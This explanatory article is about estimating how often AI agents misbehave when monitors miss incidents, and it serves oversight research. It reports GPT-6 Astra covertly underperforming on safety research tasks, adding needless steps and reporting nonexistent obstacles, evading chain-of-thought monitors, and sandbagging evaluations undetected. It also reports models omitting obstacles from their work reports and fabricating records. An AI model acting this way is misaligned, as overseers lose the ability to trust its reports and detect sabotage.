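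By September the OpenAI researcher's premise had weakened. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reported that the model could control its chain of thought better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes evaded the internal monitors on sabotage tasks. The model card calls this a "substantial decrease" in monitorability, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

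OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, and infers that evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. But such tasks can still be hard. According to Transformer, the UK's AI Security Institute found that Astra could solve maths problems without writing out any reasoning, including some that would take a human expert about half an hour.

Later evidence supports this. OpenAI's November system card, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, rates GPT-6.2 Astra as better than GPT-6 Astra at evading this kind of monitoring in some tests. Both GPT-6.2 models were also more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) studied how well models reason without writing anything down and how well they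 control what they do write. They call these imperfect proxies, but expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more capable.

Undetected misbehavior complicates comparisons between models. In OpenAI's simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misbehavior as Sol. Suppose Sol had caused 100 such incidents and the monitor had flagged 60. Thirty flags for Astra would mean 50 incidents if the monitor also caught 60% of Astra's, but 100 if it caught only 30%.

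Astra probably misbehaves less. It also did better on OpenAI's other alignment evaluations, and it evaded monitors mostly in tests that instructed it to. But we can't tell from the number of flags how much less it misbehaves unless OpenAI measures the detection probability separately for each model.

### Why finding no skilled concealment is weak evidence

In March, OpenAI said it had not detected any real-world sabotage, scheming or deliberate underperformance. A finding like that is strong evidence only if the search would probably have found such behavior.

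Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that a company's agents sometimes conceal misbehavior skilfully. If they do, the company's search has a 10% chance of finding a case. The search finds nothing. The analyst's estimate should then fall only to about 18%:

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8) = 0.18

If the search had a 90% chance of finding a case, the same result would lower the estimate to about 2%. Skilled concealment is hard to find, so the first calculation is usually closer to the truth. If the same kind of monitoring found no deliberate underperformance by Astra, that would be very weak evidence that there was none, because OpenAI has shown that the model can do this undetected.

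A company can still learn something from the absence of clumsy attempts to disable its monitors. Agents that tried would probably fail some of the time, particularly at first, and the failures would leave evidence. METR's catalogue contains many simple deceptions, a few good ones and no effective attacks on monitoring. This is roughly what one would expect if agents were still bad at hiding, but also if the best attempts had succeeded. The absence of clumsy attempts also becomes weaker evidence with each new model that is much better at controlling its reasoning.

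### A table for the incidents that escape the audit

A company can't measure the share of incidents that escapes every method, but it can calculate how much that share would matter. Let h be the share of all incidents that even the audit can't recognise. The audit's 186 then represents the remaining 1 − h, which gives:

total = 186 / (1 − h)

A *sensitivity table* shows the result for a range of assumptions. (This has nothing to do with the sensitivity of the auditors.)

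| Share that escapes even the audit (h) | Hidden incidents | Total | 95% interval for the total, if h is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 186 | 67 to 474 |
| 0.1 | 21 | 207 | 74 to 527 |
| 0.25 | 62 | 248 | 89 to 632 |
| 0.5 | 186 | 372 | 134 to 948 |
| 0.75 | 558 | 744 | 268 to 1,896 |
| 0.9 | 1,674 | 1,860 | 670 to 4,740 |

The intervals account only for chance variation in the audit sample, not for uncertainty about h, whose value the analyst assumed. Reading more sessions would narrow the intervals but wouldn't show which row is correct.

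Small values of h have little effect on the estimated number of incidents. Raising h from 0 to 0.1 adds 21 incidents, far less than the uncertainty already in the audit, while raising it from 0.75 to 0.9 adds more than a thousand. The company should therefore concentrate on ruling out high values.

An analyst who has already corrected for the auditors' mistakes shouldn't count those mistakes again in h. If the auditors missed a quarter of the incidents in a test, the correction raises the count of missed incidents from 150 to 200 and the total to 236. The formula should then start from 236, and h should cover only incidents unlike any in the test.

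Choosing h separately for different kinds of misbehavior also helps. Suppose 100 of the 186 incidents involved deleting or changing something, and 86 involved a misleading report. Deleting data usually leaves other evidence, so h might be 0.05 for the first kind, which gives an estimate of 105 incidents. If h is 0.5 for misleading reports, the estimate for those is 172. The total is 277, equivalent to an overall h of about 0.33.

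### Evidence that could limit h

The best evidence comes from records that the agent can't alter, such as a network provider's logs or backups that another team controls. The company can check these records for actions missing from the agent's own log. It could also compare the programs that are running with those sending data to the monitor, which would expose software that agents had launched with monitoring off.

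If staff checked 20,000 random unflagged sessions in this way and found no hidden incidents, the rule of three would give an upper limit of about 150 in a million sessions. Taking the audit's estimate as correct, the total would then be at most 186 + 150 = 336, and h would be at most 0.45. Software can compare two logs much faster than a person can read a session, so the company might be able to check every session. But this method can't set an upper limit on h for incidents that leave no mismatch, such as when an agent lies about the quality of its work but its logs are accurate.

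People outside the company may also have traces, like the German wiki's edit history, which researchers could read without OpenAI's help.

A company can test its auditors on incidents that outsiders found. Even if the auditors recognised all 20 incidents in such a test, they could still miss up to 14% of similar incidents, and the result wouldn't apply to incidents that leave no trace outside the company.

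Tests of concealment can help estimate h if the company also knows how often its agents try to hide something. Suppose 20% of the 186 incidents, or about 37, involved a failed attempt at concealment, and tests show that such attempts fool the auditors half of the time. There should then be one successful attempt for each failed one, so another 37 incidents are hidden. The total is 223, and h is about 0.17. If attempts succeeded 90% of the time, there would be nine successes for each failure, or about 335 hidden incidents, for a total of 521 and an h of 0.64.

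This calculation depends on tests that resemble real use. A company that instructs a model to evade its monitors measures how well the model can evade them when it tries, but the model may try less hard or less often in ordinary work. The test also has to count an evasion as successful only if it fools the auditors, who look more closely than the monitor does. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that the company now uses AI agents to search for ways a model might misbehave. These agents have found models that fabricated replacement records without telling the user. Such cases would make good test material for auditors, because a fabricated record can look like a successful repair.

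Finally, close study of known incidents can show whether the records were accurate. Anthropic edited the Mythos 5 transcript to make it clearer that the Internet was real, then had the model continue from there. At one point, this raised the share of runs in which the model mentioned that its target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it hardly changed what the model did. This is good evidence that the stated belief in a simulation didn't drive the model's actions. A quick reading of the original transcript could not have revealed this, and had led Anthropic to a milder conclusion in July.

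The company in the example could study in the same depth a few dozen sessions that its auditors had passed as clean. If it found no hidden incidents in thirty sessions, it could rule out only a rate above about one in ten, and that bound is far too high to usefully limit h. The company would learn more by choosing sessions in which an agent had both a reason to hide something and the access to do it. It couldn't extrapolate from these sessions to all million, but even one hidden incident would show that h is above zero.

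## Correcting the field rate and comparing it with the laboratory rate

The company in the invented example now has three estimates of how many incidents its million sessions contained. All of them start from the 36 incidents that the monitor and reviewers confirmed, but they differ on what share of the total those 36 were:

| Method | Share caught | Estimated total | 95% interval | Rate per 10,000 sessions |
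|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted failures | 60% | 60 | 46 to 75 | 0.60 |
| Overlap with user reports | 59% | 61 | 49 to 95 | 0.61 |
| Random audit | 19% | 186 | 67 to 474 | 1.86 |

The naive rate, from all 42 known incidents, is 0.42 per 10,000, and the laboratory rate is 3.

### Why the audit should carry most weight

The estimates of 60 and 61 agree because both methods tested the monitor on conspicuous incidents, and both estimates are probably too low for the same reason. The monitor and reviewers caught 60% of the planted failures and eight of the 14 incidents that users reported, so they probably catch a little under 60% of conspicuous incidents. Neither figure measures how many inconspicuous incidents they catch.

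Averaging the three estimates would hide this problem. Analysts often weight each estimate by its precision, which is one divided by the square of its standard deviation. The standard deviations here are about 7, 11 and 87, so the audit would get half a percent of the weight and the combined total would be 61. This method is sound when every estimate is right on average, but when two of them are biased, their narrow intervals make a wrong total look more certain.

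The audit drew its sessions at random, so conspicuous incidents were no more likely to be selected than others. The company should therefore report 186, with the interval from 67 to 474, and treat 60 as a rough lower bound. However, each of the audit's three finds represents 50 incidents, so one false alarm among them would lower the total to 136.

### How low would detection have to be?

The laboratory rate predicted 300 incidents. An analyst can ask what detection probability would reconcile that forecast with the 36 that the monitor and reviewers confirmed:

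required detection probability = incidents caught / (laboratory rate × exposure) = 36 / 300 = 0.12

The laboratory rate is therefore right if the monitor and reviewers catch 12% of incidents. The audit results are consistent with catch rates from about 8% to 54%, so the sevenfold gap between the naive field rate and the laboratory rate doesn't refute the laboratory rate. The audit would have found three or fewer incidents about 23% of the time if 300 had happened, and three or more about 14% of the time if only 100 had happened.

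The calculation can also show that a laboratory rate is too high. If the evaluators had measured 30 per 10,000, the forecast would have been 3,000 incidents, which would mean the monitor and reviewers caught only 1.2% of them. An audit would then be expected to find about 59 incidents, so if it found only three, the company could safely conclude that its test overstated the problem.

An outsider can do the same calculation with less information. If the company publishes six incidents, the laboratory rate is right when those six are 2% of all incidents. The outsider has no audit to compare this figure with, but whether the company publishes more than 2% of incidents is easier to argue about than whether the agent is safe.

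The laboratory rate is also uncertain. If it came from six incidents in 20,000 test runs, its 95% interval would be 1.1 to 6.5 per 10,000. That gives a forecast of 110 to 653 incidents, a range that contains most of the audit's interval. Even if the true field total were exactly 186, the forecast of 300 would be only 1.6 times too high. That would be a fairly good result, since OpenAI's forecasts from simulated deployment were generally off by up to a factor of two to five.

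The company needs a bigger audit to settle the argument between its managers and its safety team. Auditors who checked 100,000 unflagged sessions would find about 26 incidents if the total were 300 and about six if it were 100.

### Combining the evidence with Bayes' rule

An analyst can combine the results from the planted failures and the audit using Bayes' rule. Before looking at the audit, the analyst gives each possible detection probability a weight (the *prior*). The analyst then multiplies each weight by the chance of getting the actual audit result if that probability were correct, and rescales the products to add up to 100% (the *posterior*).

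The table uses five possible values for the detection probability and ignores chance variation in the 36. One analyst thinks the planted failures show only that detection is no better than 60%, and starts by giving all five values equal weight. Another trusts the planted failures and starts by putting 60% of the weight on a detection probability of 0.6 and 10% on each of the other four values.

| Detection probability | Rate per 10,000 | Chance that the audit finds exactly three | Posterior, equal weights | Posterior, trusting the planted failures |
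|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 7.2 | 0.0005 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 0.070 | 18% | 16% |
| 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.223 | 59% | 52% |
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.071 | 19% | 16% |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.011 | 3% | 16% |

The analysts now nearly agree, despite starting with very different views. Their average rates are 1.9 and 1.8 per 10,000, and both consider 0.2 the most likely detection probability. Three incidents were enough to outweigh a strong belief in the planted failures, because a detection probability of 0.6 would very rarely have produced those incidents.

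Without the audit or the planted failures, the analyst has only the count. Suppose the analyst considers every detection probability from 0 to 1 equally likely and has no prior view on whether the rate is large or small. With 36 confirmed incidents in a million sessions, the 95% interval for the rate is 0.32 to 14.4 per 10,000. With 360 confirmed incidents in ten million sessions, it is 0.36 to 14.4, and with unlimited data it would be 0.37 to 14.4.

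Extra exposure hardly narrows the interval because nearly all of its width comes from the prior on detection, which the count doesn't change. A bigger audit would narrow it more by reducing the uncertainty about detection. If the company read 200,000 unflagged sessions instead of 20,000 and found 30 incidents, the estimated total would still be 186, but its interval would shrink from 67–474 to 137–250.

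### When the count is zero

For the worst kinds of incident, the count is often zero. Suppose the company looked for agents copying customers' data to outside addresses and found no cases in its million sessions. By the rule of three, the 95% upper limit on the rate is 3 per million if detection is perfect. Otherwise, the limit has to be divided by the detection probability:

upper limit = 3 / (exposure × detection probability)

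The limit is 25 per million if the detection probability is 12%, and about 38 per million if it is 8%. If the detection probability is unknown, no limit can be calculated.

Because the company has caught no real cases, it must either assume the 12% or estimate it from planted failures of the same kind, which are probably too easy to catch. The auditors also found no such case in 20,000 sessions, which gives an upper limit of 150 per million sessions without requiring the monitor's detection probability. The monitor's count of zero is more informative than the audit's only if the company can show that the monitor catches at least 2% of such cases.

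Uncertainty about detection also makes a zero less informative than the average suggests. Suppose the detection probability is either 2% or 22%, and the analyst thinks these equally likely. The average is 12%, but the upper limit is about 115 per million instead of 25, because a zero is unsurprising if the monitor is the poor one. (If half of the incidents had a 2% chance of detection and the other half a 22% chance, the average would be the right figure to use and the limit would be 25.)

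### Severe and minor incidents need separate corrections

Suppose six of the 36 confirmed incidents were severe and 30 were minor, and the monitor and reviewers catch 60% of severe incidents but only 17% of minor ones. The corrected totals are 10 severe incidents and 176 minor ones. An analyst who applied the overall detection rate of 19% to both would report 31 severe incidents, about three times the corrected total. Severe incidents make up one in six confirmed incidents but only about one in 19 of all incidents.

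The company's own audit is too small to give these separate figures. Even if all three finds were minor, there could still be up to 150 severe incidents among the unflagged sessions, by the rule of three. The company would have to sample more heavily where severe incidents could happen. It should also split the laboratory rate by severity, because an evaluation that mostly counts false claims of success is a poor predictor of how often databases are deleted.

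Severe incidents aren't always easier to catch. In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, thezvi quotes an OpenAI report on sessions in which Astra added unnecessary steps, dropped working solutions, or reported obstacles that did not exist. OpenAI's monitors did not flag this as misalignment, and in most of the sessions the model's written reasoning contained no obvious decision to do poor work.

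OpenAI then gave Astra matched coding tasks, describing some as safety research and others as capabilities work. Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden marking scheme for the tasks described as safety research and about 16% for the others. Telling it to be careful widened the gap by half. An OpenAI researcher said there was no evidence that the model was underperforming strategically, and suggested that it found the tasks dubious but did not want to refuse openly.

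No single session in such a test is proof of misbehavior, since any agent sometimes does poor work. The misbehavior shows up in the difference between two averages, so reviewers would struggle to confirm a case even if the monitor flagged it, and a count of confirmed incidents would probably leave most of it out. For this kind of misbehavior, the company should report the difference in performance instead of a rate per session.

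### When the count rises

A rising count can mean that agents misbehave more often, that people use them more, that the monitor has improved, or that people have become more willing to report. Suppose the monitor and reviewers confirm 72 incidents in the next period, twice as many as before. The company had 1.5 times as many sessions, and its updated monitor and reviewers caught 75% of the same planted failures instead of 60%, which is 1.25 times as many. Dividing 2 by 1.5 and then by 1.25 gives 1.07, so the estimated rate of misbehavior has hardly changed. Allowing only for chance, the 95% interval for that ratio is about 0.7 to 1.6.

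Even if planted failures are easier to detect than real incidents in both periods, they still give the right correction as long as detection of both improved by the same factor.

The company can use the monitor's list to check whether users have become more willing to report incidents. Users had reported eight of the 36 incidents that the monitor and reviewers confirmed, or 22%. If they report 24 of the 72 in the next period, or 33%, the share reported has risen by half, and the company should expect 50% more reports even if use and misbehavior stay the same. This comparison works only if the monitor still catches the same mixture of incidents.

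Mengesha and colleagues make a similar argument for comparing periods instead of estimating totals. A stable bias cancels out: if a database records one case in a thousand in both years, the ratio between the years is still correct. They classify a trend by whether exposure and harm per use are rising or falling:

| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per use rising | Escalating | Concentrating |
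| Harm per use falling | Mitigating | Receding |

The team estimates that the share of the chatbot conversations it studied about suicide and self-harm that got a bad response fell from 60% in 2024 to about 33% in 2025. The class depends only on the direction of this change, so these conversations count as "mitigating" even though the total harm grew.

The change was much sharper than these yearly figures suggest. The team assumed that ChatGPT's default model gave a bad response 60% of the time until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. By December, the assumed share was far below the yearly average. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect changes within a period, so a spike that has already reversed can look like a steady rise.

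To allow for uncertainty, the team roughly judged that each harm estimate could be wrong by a factor of two and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5. Its classifier then gave 58.6% of the weight to "mitigating" (an improvement), 9.8% to "escalating" (a deterioration) and 31.6% to "unclassifiable". The team's cases on cyberattacks and deepfake scams were classed as unclassifiable, partly because attackers don't report how many attempts they make.

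Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, also borrow from epidemiology, but they try to place each type of incident in one of six phases. The first is "no evidenced occurrence", which they define as a lack of evidence, not as evidence of safety. The later phases range from rare incidents through rapid growth to a persistent level that safeguards may or may not reduce. They correct the counts for reporting delays, divide them by a measure of exposure, and adjust for media attention. They then use a statistical model to look for changes of phase.

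The team tested this on self-driving cars because California requires companies to report both collisions and miles driven. The AI Incident Database listed 75 incidents involving these cars between July 2014 and February 2025. The incidents took an average of 170 days to be reported, and 57% of the months had none.

A delay of that length makes the counts for recent months much too low. If delays followed the simplest pattern, with a constant chance of a report each day, the database would now hold only 16% of incidents from 30 days ago, 65% of those from 180 days ago and 88% of those from a year ago. Analysts correct for this by dividing each month's count by the share they expect to have arrived. But they estimate the delays from reported incidents, so the correction doesn't account for incidents that are never reported. It also fails if delays change, as when a company searches its old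 transcripts and adds several months' incidents in one day.

Exposure is harder to measure for deepfakes. Abraham and colleagues used the number of "stars" that developers had given to eight popular deepfake projects on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and halved the value of a star every 24 months. Stars measure developers' interest, and a fraudster who uses a commercial service adds none. The result is a better guide than a raw count to roughly when use began to grow quickly, but it can't be used to calculate a rate.

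Abraham and colleagues concluded that their model and others like it could not reliably determine the phase from incident data. Their 75 incidents over 128 months were too few even to test how many phases the model should have, so they chose six to match their definitions. They recommend that panels of experts decide the phase, using the corrected data as one input. That is reasonable for public databases, but a company with its own logs, planted failures and audits can measure most of what those experts would have to guess.

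### Anthropic's inference from behavior to risk

Developers also use observed behavior to judge the risk of something worse than any incident so far. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report argues that the company's models are very unlikely to have "unknown severe pervasive misalignment", which roughly means a serious tendency to act against people's intentions across many situations that Anthropic hasn't detected. The Next Web notes that the company nevertheless raised its rating of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

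One of the report's supporting claims is that experience with earlier models makes such misalignment unlikely. This is like inferring a rate from zero observed incidents, but counting models instead of sessions. If a company had released ten models and a perfect test had shown all ten to be free of severe misalignment, the 95% upper limit on each model's chance of being severely misaligned would be about 26%. If the test caught only half of cases, the limit would be 52%. Ten models is a small sample, and the calculation also assumes that the next model resembles the earlier ones. Anthropic acknowledges as a limitation of the report that abilities and tendencies may change suddenly with scale.

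Besides that argument, Anthropic cites experiments with training processes designed to produce misalignment, the training its current models received, and its tests of how they behave. It says each of the four arguments makes such misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and concludes that it is "very unlikely" overall. Four independent arguments could justify that stronger conclusion, but if they share a weakness, such as tests that a model can recognise, their agreement is much weaker evidence, as was the agreement between 60 and 61 in the example. Anthropic also acknowledges that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

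METR (2026) raised this problem in an earlier review of Anthropic's February report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR mainly disagreed with Anthropic about how sensitive the company's alignment assessment was if Claude could tell it was being tested.

METR's staff returned to the subject on 20 October with *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They call their examination of the August argument a relatively lightweight review. According to thezvi, METR questioned the risk report's methodology but affirmed that the risk is low. Those positions are compatible, since a conclusion can be right even if the argument for it is weak.

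The reviewers relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could check whether its conclusions followed from its evidence but couldn't independently measure how much misbehavior Anthropic's tests and monitors miss. Their agreement shouldn't count as a second measurement of the level of risk. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but Jurkovic and colleagues say that it redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions during the process.

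### What a published field rate should state

Most published figures omit information that readers need to check them. For example, Anthropic's count of four intrusions excluded an incident that the UK's AI Security Institute had reported from its own testing of Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic disclosed the exclusion in the same post, but it isn't apparent from the number alone. In the filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic also acknowledges that its monitoring doesn't cover every deployment and may miss subtle misbehavior, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research*. To correct a rate for incomplete coverage, readers need to know which deployments it excludes and how much they are used.

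A good place to start is the question that the rate answers. Mengesha and colleagues suggest a fixed form with four parts: among a given group that had a given opportunity for harm, how many harmful events happened in a given time? Filling it in forces the analyst to define both the incident and the exposure. The company also needs to publish the results of its detection tests, including the shares that GovAI recommends. For the invented example, a complete statement would look like this:

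| What to state | The company's entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Among customers' agent sessions in the period, how many contained an incident under the published definition? |
| Exposure | 1,000,000 sessions, checked against billing records |
| Coverage | Share of sessions that the monitor read, with every platform or period it left out |
| Count | 36 from the monitor and reviewers and 14 from users, with 8 on both lists, so 42 in all |
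| Dates | When the incidents happened, and when the company took the count |
| Naive rate | 0.42 per 10,000 |
| Audit | 3 incidents in 20,000 random unflagged sessions |
| Auditors' mistakes | Share of known incidents they recognised, and how many of the three finds a second reviewer upheld |
| Planted failures | 120 of 200 caught, by type and difficulty, with how staff made them |
| Known gaps | No sample of dismissed flags, although at least one incident was lost there |
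| Corrected rate | 1.86 per 10,000, with a 95% interval from 0.67 to 4.74 |
| Severity | Separate counts and corrections for severe and minor incidents, or a statement that the audit was too small |
| Concealed incidents | None assumed; the rate would be 3.72 if half of all incidents escaped even the audit |
| Laboratory rate | 3 per 10,000 runs, with the number of runs; correct if the monitor and reviewers catch 12% of incidents |
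| Changes | Any new model, monitor, definition or reporting form during the period |
| Outside checks | Who checked the figures, what records they saw, and whether the company could veto their report |
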